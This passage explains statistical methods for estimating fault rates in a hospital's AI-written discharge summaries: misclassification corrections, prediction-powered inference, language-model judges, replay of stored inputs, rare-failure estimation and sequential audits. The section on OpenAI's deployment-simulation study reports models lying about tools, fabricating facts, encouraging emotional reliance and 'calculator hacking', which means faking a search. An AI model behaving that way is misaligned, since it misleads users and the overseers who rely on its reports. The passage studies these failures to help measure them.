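More sampling would narrow the range slowly. In a later price-fixing case, *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia asked for a margin of 3 percentage points on the estimated sensitivity, but let the parties stop after checking 2,500 discarded documents even if they hadn't reached that margin. The hospital's margin after 2,500 checks would be about 11 points, and getting it down to 3 would take roughly 27,000 checks.

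The pharmacists would probably make better use of their time by examining the three missed summaries closely. If all three omit an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter, the hospital can search the summaries of every patient with scanned letters. It should then take a fresh sample from the summaries the new search doesn't cover.

Statisticians call this design *two-phase sampling*. A quick, imperfect check covers everything, and its results determine where reviewers apply a slower one.

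### Correcting a flagged count

Sometimes an organization has only a count of flags and some figures for the classifier's accuracy from an earlier test. The count is too high because of false alarms and too low because of misses. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction for both that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from what makes up the flagged share:

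flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' answers.

For a rare fault, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The table assumes that the classifier flags 2% of summaries and has a sensitivity of 0.80:

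| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Bad summaries among 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.27% | about 2,530 |
| 0.985 | 0.64% | about 1,270 |
| 0.98 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.975 | −0.65% | impossible |

A drop of half a percentage point in specificity halves the estimate. To measure specificity to within half a point, the hospital would need about 1,500 summaries it already knows are good.

In Edwards and colleagues' example from an HIV survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. With no false positives among those 32, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

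Small accuracy tests are common with AI as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, then applied the correction. In a test on 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 9%. A classifier with that range may be good enough for counting something common, but the hospital couldn't use it to estimate how common a fault is if the fault affects only 1% of its summaries.

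Accuracy figures for a judge may not carry over from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. Using one model's accuracy figures for both could make the worse model look better, with an interval narrow enough to be convincing. If the hospital tested its classifier on summaries from the March version of its system, it should retest the classifier on summaries from the June version.

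### Prediction-powered inference

The hospital doesn't need figures for sensitivity and specificity if its reviewers can check a random sample of the same summaries. In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), they compare their own verdicts on the sample with the classifier's, and use the gap to correct the classifier's overall count:

true rate = flagged share of all outputs + (share of the sample that reviewers find bad − share of the sample that the classifier flags)

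For example, suppose the classifier flags 2.0% of all summaries and 2.2% of the summaries in a sample, and reviewers find that 1.5% of the sample is bad. The classifier's figure for the sample is 0.7 points too high, so subtracting 0.7 points from 2.0% gives an estimate of 1.3% for all summaries.

A weak classifier can make this estimate worse than the reviewers' results alone. An extension called PPI++ therefore adds a weight, λ (lambda), for how much to rely on the classifier:

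true rate = share of the sample that reviewers find bad + λ × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Analysts choose the value that gives the narrowest margin. With a λ of 0.6, the estimate in the example is 1.38%.

A newer extension, RePPI, replaces the single weight with a machine-learning model that predicts the reviewers' verdict from the classifier's output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as a method of this kind can be. RePPI helps mainly when the classifier gives a graded score. The paper also proved that ordinary PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

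The differences are easier to judge in the hospital's terms. The table gives approximate margins for the estimate of 2,790 bad summaries if pharmacists check 1,900 in total:

| Method | Which summaries they check | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' results alone | Random, from all 200,000 | ±1,060 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Random, from all 200,000 | ±1,050 |
| PPI | Random, from all 200,000 | ±900 |
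| PPI++ | Random, from all 200,000 | ±740 |
| Two-phase sampling | 400 flagged, 1,500 not flagged | ±480 |

With these numbers, using the classifier to choose which summaries to check helps more than applying any formula afterwards. PPI is most useful when the pharmacists have already checked a plain random sample, perhaps because they started before anyone had built the classifier.

### Language models as judges

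The hospital's classifier may itself be a language model that receives the summary, the patient's record and the defect definition. Asking it the same question ten times and taking the majority answer may add little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested repeated voting with 52,500 judgments from seven models of up to 32 billion parameters. On their main benchmark, ten votes by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent votes.

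The votes aren't independent because the same model reads the same text each time. If an unusual abbreviation misleads it once, it will probably mislead it again. The formula for clustered outputs therefore applies. When the correlation between votes is 0.8, ten votes are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of votes can be worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25.

A few human labels helped much more. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the right answer for a tenth of the items, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 12 percentage points to about 3, in settings where the judge was better than chance. The way they chose those items made the result look somewhat better than it should, as they acknowledge. The labels also didn't improve the judge's classification of individual items, so they wouldn't help the hospital find the right patients.

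Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave the same language questions to nine models from seven families and found that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

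Newer models are more accurate, but they can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. Adding the five small models to a panel of six stronger ones raised its independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 votes to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was still right slightly less often than that of the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

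A judge also needs the same defect definition as the human reviewers. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on math answers with those of native speakers of 11 languages. They almost always agreed on whether an answer was wrong, with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But kappa was only 0.09 on whether the model had made one type of mistake, which Claude's instructions defined more broadly than the native speakers' instructions did. When Beesetty gave Claude the native speakers' instructions word for word, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two human groups.

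Beesetty's original procedure also allowed only one label per wrong answer, although half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one type of mistake. Depending on which type the procedure tested for first, the share with that mistake ranged from 26% to 76%. If the hospital's judge can record only one fault per summary, it may label a missing allergy "wrong dose". The hospital should ask the judge about allergies in a separate question.

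### When the human reviewer is wrong

All these corrections assume that the human reviewer's verdict is correct. But even trained radiologists contradict each other and their own earlier readings. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read the same 65 lung scans twice, and each contradicted their own first reading on 17% to 32% of the scans. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five readers made follow-up recommendations for the same 60 cases, and their recommendations differed in 39% of pairwise comparisons.

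Pharmacists should disagree less than radiologists, because deciding whether a summary mentions penicillin is easier than reading a lung scan. But some disagreement in radiology comes from what readers know beforehand, and that could affect pharmacists too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. The hospital should therefore not tell its pharmacists which summaries the classifier flagged or which patients came to harm.

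Reviewers' mistakes affect the hospital's estimates in different ways. If the pharmacists miss one in five of the bad summaries in each pile, the true total is about 3,490 instead of 2,790, but the classifier's estimated sensitivity is still 86%.

Wrongly failing a good summary distorts the result much more in the unflagged pile, where almost every summary is good. If pharmacists make that mistake once in 500 good summaries, they will report about three bad ones in a sample of 1,500 even when there are none. Reviewer error could therefore account for the whole estimate of 390 missed summaries. A second pharmacist can recheck those three in a few minutes to guard against this. Rechecking all 1,497 that passed would take much longer, but the hospital can recheck some of them and plant a few known bad summaries to see whether reviewers catch them.

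### Estimating what two searches missed

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases neither of them found. Suppose the classifier leads the hospital to 200 bad summaries. Pharmacists who work separately, starting from prescriptions, find 150, and 100 summaries are on both lists. The pharmacists therefore found half of the classifier's 200. If they also found half of all the bad summaries, there must be about 300:

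total = number on one list × number on the other / number on both

The two lists contain 250 different summaries, so about 50 are still missing.

Someone first has to match the lists correctly. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared official death records for 2015 with a news organization's list of 1,086 deaths. The researchers couldn't match 95 of the deaths on the news list and had to assume how many of them the official records had classified correctly. Matching is easier for the hospital if every summary has its own number.

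The method also assumes that the searches are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, the estimated total will be too low. If it makes the case less likely to be on the other, the estimate will be too high. An overestimate could happen if one team searched only typed records and the other only scanned letters, because few summaries would appear on both lists.

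Underestimates are probably the greater danger for AI outputs. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* points out that two teams working separately can still produce dependent lists, because some cases are easier for everyone to find. Language-model judges are especially likely to have this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 bad summaries and two judges each find 800. If their misses are as strongly correlated as the errors that Hossain and colleagues measured, about 730 summaries will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 877. The judges have found 870 between them, so only seven seem to be left, when the real number is 130.

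Two lists alone can't reveal this. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, cites earlier work showing that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. The French review recommends using at least three sources, because a third lets researchers check whether the other two overlap more than they would if they were independent.

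A random sample avoids most of the difficulty, because a summary's chance of selection doesn't depend on how easy the fault is to find, though the reviewer still has to notice the fault. A hospital with a complete list of its summaries should sample the unflagged ones instead of relying on the overlap between two searches. Capture–recapture is more useful for counting harmed patients, because the hospital may have only complaints and readmission records to work from.

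## Re-running the model on stored inputs

The owner of an AI system can often come close to repeating the run that produced a bad output, by giving the model the same stored input again. A food maker can't do this with last month's batch, nor a blood bank with an old donation. The hospital can send the index patient's record back to the model and see whether the new summary also leaves out the penicillin allergy. It can do so 50 times, or change one thing in the record and try again.

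### What the hospital must have saved

A re-run, or *replay*, is only informative if it recreates the original conditions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the places where two runs of an AI system can diverge. For the hospital, their list comes to roughly this:

| Part of the system | What to save | What may have changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | The supplier may have replaced it |
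| Sampling | Settings and random seed | Someone may have adjusted the settings |
| Context | The full text sent to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | Staff may have edited the patient's record |
| Surrounding software | Versions of the code that checks drafts and retries failures | A new check may now catch the fault |
| Tools | What each database or service returned | A live database returns today's data |

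The context is probably the easiest part of a replay to get wrong. After the index failure, hospital staff may well have copied the allergy from a scanned letter into the allergy field. A replay from the live record would then produce a good summary, and the fault would seem to have gone away.

Even with everything saved, the same input can give a different output. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. A saved seed repeats the random picks, and a *temperature* setting of zero removes them by always taking the most probable token. But servers process several users' requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text may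 then differ.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with showing that batch size is the main cause of differences between runs at temperature zero, and describes exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem. Most customers don't have exact repetition yet. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. A hospital that buys its model as an online service can't control the batches, so it should plan to re-run stored inputs many times instead of once.

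### One output, one input, all inputs

Someone has to read a particular past summary to find out whether it was bad, because re-running the index patient's record can't show this. If the model omits the allergy in 18% of runs on that record, a re-run will include it 82% of the time, even when the summary in the family doctor's files omits it. If the hospital didn't keep the summary, it should ask the doctor for a copy.

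Re-runs can measure how often one input leads to a bad output. Suppose the hospital re-runs the index patient's record 50 times and nine of the new summaries omit the allergy. The estimated rate for that record is 18%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 31%. This result can't show how many of the other 240,000 summaries are bad. It is equally consistent with about 43,200 bad summaries, if every record has the same rate, and with none, if this record is the only one that causes the error.

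The failure rate across all patients is the average of the rates for their individual records, so it depends on how many records resemble the index patient's. Say 2,400 records have the same kind of scanned letter and the model fails on them 18% of the time, while it fails on the other 237,600 once in 100,000 times. The hospital should expect about 434 bad summaries, all but two or three of them from the 2,400.

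Similar inputs can produce bad outputs at very different rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless rewording could change a request's rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. The researchers also sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most probable token, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. A single clean re-run is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe.

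To estimate the overall rate by replay, the hospital should run many records once each. Suppose it can do 3,000 runs. If it draws 3,000 records at random and every new summary is good, the upper bound on the rate of bad summaries is 0.1%. If it instead runs 60 random records 50 times each, and outputs from the same record have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for clustered samples treats the 3,000 runs as equivalent to about 118 independent ones, so the upper bound is 2.5% even if every summary is good.

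But if the hospital still has its old summaries, it can read a random sample of them to estimate the past rate directly, without relying on a faithful replay. Replay is more useful for testing a cause or a repair. Suppose the hospital types the allergy into the allergy field of the index record, re-runs it 50 times and finds no omissions, compared with nine in the 50 runs before the change. If the change had made no difference, the chance of all nine failures falling in the first 50 runs would be about 1 in 760. The hospital can also run older versions of the system on the same record to help date the fault.

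### OpenAI's replays of past conversations

OpenAI has tested how well replay predicts failure rates on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. An AI judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real conversations and compared the rates. (A failure that the judge can't recognize would be missing from both sides.)

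The work used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, and any conversation with an attached file. If the hospital's fault came from scanned letters, leaving out attachments would hide it completely.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

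| Misbehavior | Rate for the previous model | Predicted by replay | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 across three releases. Many rates barely changed from one model to the next, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The team settled its final method and predictions after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. For that model, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall as replay, which was closer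 in only 11 of the 20 categories. Replay did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer prediction in 8 of 11 categories.

The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, as an incident investigator would. The replayed rates still differed from the real ones, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replayed replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and says it has since fixed this.

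An investigator can't assume that running the same model on the same inputs will reproduce the original error rate. The hospital can test its replay setup on a common fault. If 60 of 3,000 stored summaries misstate a follow-up date but only 20 of their replays do, the replay setup is missing some condition that contributed to the original errors.

Replay is harder when the model can use tools. An agent that can send email might email a real doctor during the replay. For about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's own staff, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. That model had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to live services. A second model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids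 and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is about what guessing would give.

An organization that hasn't kept its inputs could try borrowing some. The team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private conversations. That is better than one might have expected, because OpenAI points out that people who share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and that habits have changed since then. Hospital records probably vary more from place to place than chats do, so borrowed records would be a last resort.

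Replay is also a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have less than a 10% chance of including it.

### Failures too rare to count

Suppose the model's supplier repairs the fault by *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on good examples. The hospital then re-runs the index record 50 times and finds no omissions. The upper bound on the omission rate for that one record is still 5.8%. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean re-runs, and someone would have to judge them all.

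Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it common, measuring the higher rate, and working back to the original one. Their main example is a small model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison instead.

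**Amplify.** Fine-tuning changed the probability of each next token. ALE reverses that change and then exaggerates it:

ln *p*_α = ln *p*_before + α × (ln *p*_before − ln *p*_after) − a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the repaired model, 0 gives the model before the repair, and higher values give a model worse than either.

**Locate.** The method needs a value of α where failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate is still rising in a straight line. An invented example with a single token shows why. Suppose the model picks an unsafe token 2% of the time before the repair and 0.1% after:

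| α | Chance of the unsafe token | Repaired rate, if estimated from here by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (repaired) | 0.1% | (true value) |
| 0 (before repair) | 2% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 29% | 0.42% |
| 2 | 89% | 34% |

Near 100%, the failure rate has little room to rise, so the line flattens and the estimate becomes useless. To avoid that region, ALE generates a small batch of outputs at each of a range of α values, typically 128, and measures how far their token probabilities have moved from the original model's. These shifts roughly trace the failure curve without anyone having to judge the outputs, and ALE picks the highest α on the curve's straight part.

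**Estimate.** ALE then generates 1,024 outputs at that α and labels each one as good or bad. In the password example α was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 failed. Counting gives the failure rate at that point, but extending a line also requires its slope. ALE gets the slope from the same batch. For each failed output, the token probabilities show how quickly that exact text becomes more likely as α rises, and the average over the failed outputs estimates the slope of the log failure rate. The estimated rate at any lower value β is:

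rate at β = rate at α × *e*^(−slope × (α − β))

The researchers compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three, at rates down to a few in 100,000. In addition to the 1,024 outputs, the search for α typically took two or three thousand unlabeled ones. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs, all of which must be labeled.

ALE's estimates can be misleading when the amplified failures differ from the real ones. On one task, which was to write code to convert a file safely, the repaired model failed eight times in 100,000 direct runs, and ALE's estimate was about eight times too low. All eight failing programs used the safe function but mishandled an error, and only one of the eight appeared among the amplified failures. On another task, the estimate was five times too high. All the evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces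 of code.

The hospital would also need the token probabilities of both the old and the repaired model, which it could get for an open model but probably not from a commercial supplier. The tests used fixed prompts, so the results are rates for single inputs.

Angell and colleagues use a different method, *importance sampling*. They adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the adjustment. If the adjusted model writes a particular answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. They estimated rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling.

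Importance sampling doesn't depend on a straight line, but it can count only the failures that the adjusted model writes. Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with importance sampling that used their own amplified models. On short expressions, which fail in only one way, importance sampling had a typical error of a factor of 1.19, against 1.36 for ALE, but it used about four times as many labels. On longer functions, it sometimes missed the kind of failure that mattered. In one case its estimate was about 60 times too low, while ALE's was 1.3 times too high. ALE seems the safer choice when a fault can take several forms. A hospital that runs both methods should be suspicious if their estimates disagree.

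Neither method gives the hospital its overall rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion for a fixed input, but note that the risk in actual use may average over many inputs, so the hospital would have to repeat the estimate on a random sample of records. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study rare failures across random inputs. They report that some methods return an estimate of exactly zero, which shouldn't reassure the hospital, because it means only that the method never found an input that triggers the failure.

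### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

All of these methods start from a known fault. But reviewers checking summaries for missing allergies may notice a wrong dose or another patient's test result, and then wonder what other errors the files contain.

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate the chance that the next output will show a new kind of failure, known as the *Good–Turing* estimate:

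chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / outputs checked

Suppose pharmacists read 1,000 summaries for any fault and find 14 kinds, six of which appear only once. If they had read any one of those six summaries last, its fault would have been new to them, so the chance that the next summary contains a new kind is about 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%. At that rate, about 1,400 of the remaining 239,000 summaries would have a fault that isn't on the pharmacists' list.

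The pharmacists will probably want to recalculate the chance of finding a new kind of failure as they go and stop when it is low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often they check it. It works like a series of bets that the chance is below some limit, say 10%. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1, gains 5% after every output with no new kind of failure, and loses 45% after every output with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game is fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 10%.

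A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had helped identify 538 kinds of failure. The chance of finding a new kind started at about 15% and fell slowly. Showing that it was below 10% required checking 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheaper, less reliable judge for most of the labeling cut the number of trusted labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

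The estimate depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. It will be higher if the hospital treats a missing penicillin allergy and a missing latex allergy as different kinds than if it treats them as one. If every failure counts as its own kind, the chance never falls. Li and colleagues suggest that developers call a failure new if none of the existing fixes would have prevented it. The hospital could use the same rule, but it should also look at how serious each new kind is, because the estimate gives a misspelled ward name the same weight as a tenfold overdose.

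## Election audits that sample until the answer is clear

Election officials in several US states use a rule set in advance to decide when to stop checking ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count becomes the official result.

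The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. As *Auditing Elections* explains, an audit with a risk limit of 5% has at least a 95% chance of ending in a full count if a full count would show a different winner. The chance that a candidate who passes the audit actually lost isn't necessarily 5%, because it also depends on how often voting machines report the wrong winner, which is probably rare.

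An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it samples. Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* that officials need a separate check that the ballots are complete and accurate enough for a hand count to show the true winner. The hospital's list of summaries needs a similar check.

### Seventy-three ballots in Colorado, five million in Georgia

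In November 2024, officials in Douglas County, Colorado, checked 73 of 248,173 ballot cards (a ballot can have more than one card) in an audit with a 3% risk limit. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Douglas County Audit Report* (2024) shows that every card matched the machine's record of it, so the audit ended after one round.

So few cards were enough because the county's own race wasn't close. The winning candidate for county commissioner led by 29,760 votes, equal to 12% of the number of cards. Misreading one card can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when a machine counts a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. So if the wrong candidate won, the machines must have misread at least 6% of the cards. The chance that 73 random cards would include no misread card is then at most 0.94^73, or about 1%.

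Douglas County could compare each card with the machine's own record of it. Where the machines keep no such records, officials use *ballot polling*, in which they read random ballots and see whether the winner is ahead among them. Polling takes far more ballots in a close race. As *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) sets out, the sample grows with 1/margin for comparison and with 1/margin² for polling. These are approximate sizes for two candidates and a risk limit of 5%, if the machines made no mistakes:

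| Margin | Ballots to compare | Ballots to poll, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 49 | 420 |
| 3% | 199 | 6,700 |
| 0.3% | 1,996 | 670,000 |

The Colorado Secretary of State's *A new kind of election audit* (2017) reports that Colorado became the first state to complete a risk-limiting audit in 2017. *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Audits (RLA)* (McBurnett, 2018) reports that 50 counties used ballot-comparison audits and six used ballot-polling audits, with a risk limit of 20% for the polling. Twenty people each roll a ten-sided die, and a public program uses the digits to select ballots at random, so nobody can steer the sample. The hospital could select summaries the same way once it has finalized its list of them.

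Georgia officials originally planned to audit a sample of ballots from the 2020 presidential race, which had a margin of 0.3%. According to the Carter Center's *Georgia Risk Limiting Audit 2024*, the race was so close that retrieving the sampled ballots would have been more work than counting them all. Between November 11 and 19, staff in all 159 counties counted just over five million ballots by hand. The hand count confirmed Joe Biden's win, with 2,475,141 votes to Donald Trump's 2,462,857, a margin of 12,284, according to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that assisted the state.

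The full count also had errors. Earlier research had led VotingWorks to expect hand and machine counts to differ by 1.0% to 1.5%, several times Biden's lead. In Georgia, the two counts differed by only 0.1% in total votes, and the errors largely canceled out, so the margin moved by 0.01 percentage points. The hospital can't rely on errors canceling out. If a reviewer misses one bad summary and wrongly fails a good one, the number of bad summaries is still right, but the patient whose bad summary was missed gets no warning.

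In 2024, Georgia needed to count only 442 batches of ballots to confirm the presidential result at a risk limit of 5%. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports that 381 of the batches matched the machine count exactly.

### Why an ordinary sample can't grow until it looks good

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the investigator chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. Every extra look is another chance for a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the totals for a trial of two equally good treatments, in which researchers test for a difference at regular intervals as patients join:

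| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Five looks at one trial have a lower chance because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

The hospital may be tempted to keep extending its sample until it gets the result it wants, which makes a false conclusion more likely. Suppose exactly 1% of its summaries are bad, and it wants to announce, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. It plans to check 299 summaries and make the announcement if none are bad. One is bad, so it extends the sample to 473, the right size if it had planned to allow one bad summary. It extends the sample to 628 after a second bad summary, 773 after a third and 913 after a fourth. Each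 sample size would be valid if the hospital had chosen it in advance. But if it gives itself all five chances, it will wrongly announce that the rate is below 1% about 12% of the time.

### Wald's test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald described a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action (*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*). The investigator decides how much risk of a wrong choice to allow. Statisticians call this rule the *sequential probability ratio test*.

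The hospital first has to choose four numbers:

- *p*₀, an acceptable rate of bad summaries: 0.1%
- *p*₁, an unacceptable rate: 1%
- α, the risk of rejecting the summaries when the rate is acceptable: 5%
- β, the risk of accepting them when the rate is unacceptable: 5%

Reviewers then draw summaries one at a time and keep a running ratio of how likely their results would be at the unacceptable rate to how likely they would be at the acceptable one. The ratio starts at 1 and changes with each summary:

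- Good summary: multiply by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991
- Bad summary: multiply by *p*₁/*p*₀ = 10

They accept when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19, and reject when it rises to (1 − β)/α, which is 19. If the ratio is between those limits, they draw another summary.

Each good summary lowers the natural logarithm of the ratio by 0.00905, and the logarithm must fall by ln 19, or 2.944, for acceptance. Dividing gives 325.4, so acceptance takes 326 good summaries in a row. A bad summary multiplies the ratio by 10, which takes about 254 more good summaries to undo.

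| Bad summaries so far | Accept once this many are good | Reject if no more than this many are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | – |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |
| 4 | 1,344 | 692 |

One bad summary can't lead to rejection, because it can't raise the ratio above 10, but two can lead to rejection if reviewers find both before they have seen 184 good ones.

Wald's limits are approximate. With these numbers, the true risk of wrongly accepting a rate of 1% is about 5%, and the risk of wrongly rejecting a rate of 0.1% is only about 2%. The hospital may want to reduce the risk of wrong acceptance further, since that is the mistake that could hurt patients. Reducing β to 1% raises the first requirement from 326 good summaries to 504.

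Wald's test usually needs fewer summaries than a sample of fixed size. To keep both risks to 5%, a fixed sample would need 628 summaries, while Wald's test needs about 410 on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 250 if it is 1%. But an unlucky run can last much longer, and the test has no built-in limit. The ISO (2017) standard for these plans therefore includes *curtailment values*, which cap the sample.

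Reviewers should draw the summaries in random order from the whole list. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard, assumes that faults occur randomly and independently. If the hospital worked through its files by date instead, it could read 326 good summaries from January and accept the whole year's summaries, even though the fault began in March.

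### Between the two rates, and after a rejection

The test makes promises only about rates of 0.1% or less and 1% or more. In between, it still ends in acceptance or rejection, but luck plays a large part in which:

| True rate | Bad summaries among 240,000 | Chance that the test accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 240 | 98% |
| 0.3% | 720 | 73% |
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 38% |
| 1% | 2,400 | 5% |

A hospital with 720 allergies missing from its files would probably pass. If it thinks 720 is too many, it should lower the unacceptable rate before the test starts. That brings the two rates closer together, so the test will need a larger sample.

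Even a correct acceptance can leave 240 patients with a dangerous summary, so the hospital still has to fix every bad summary it finds and search for others like it.
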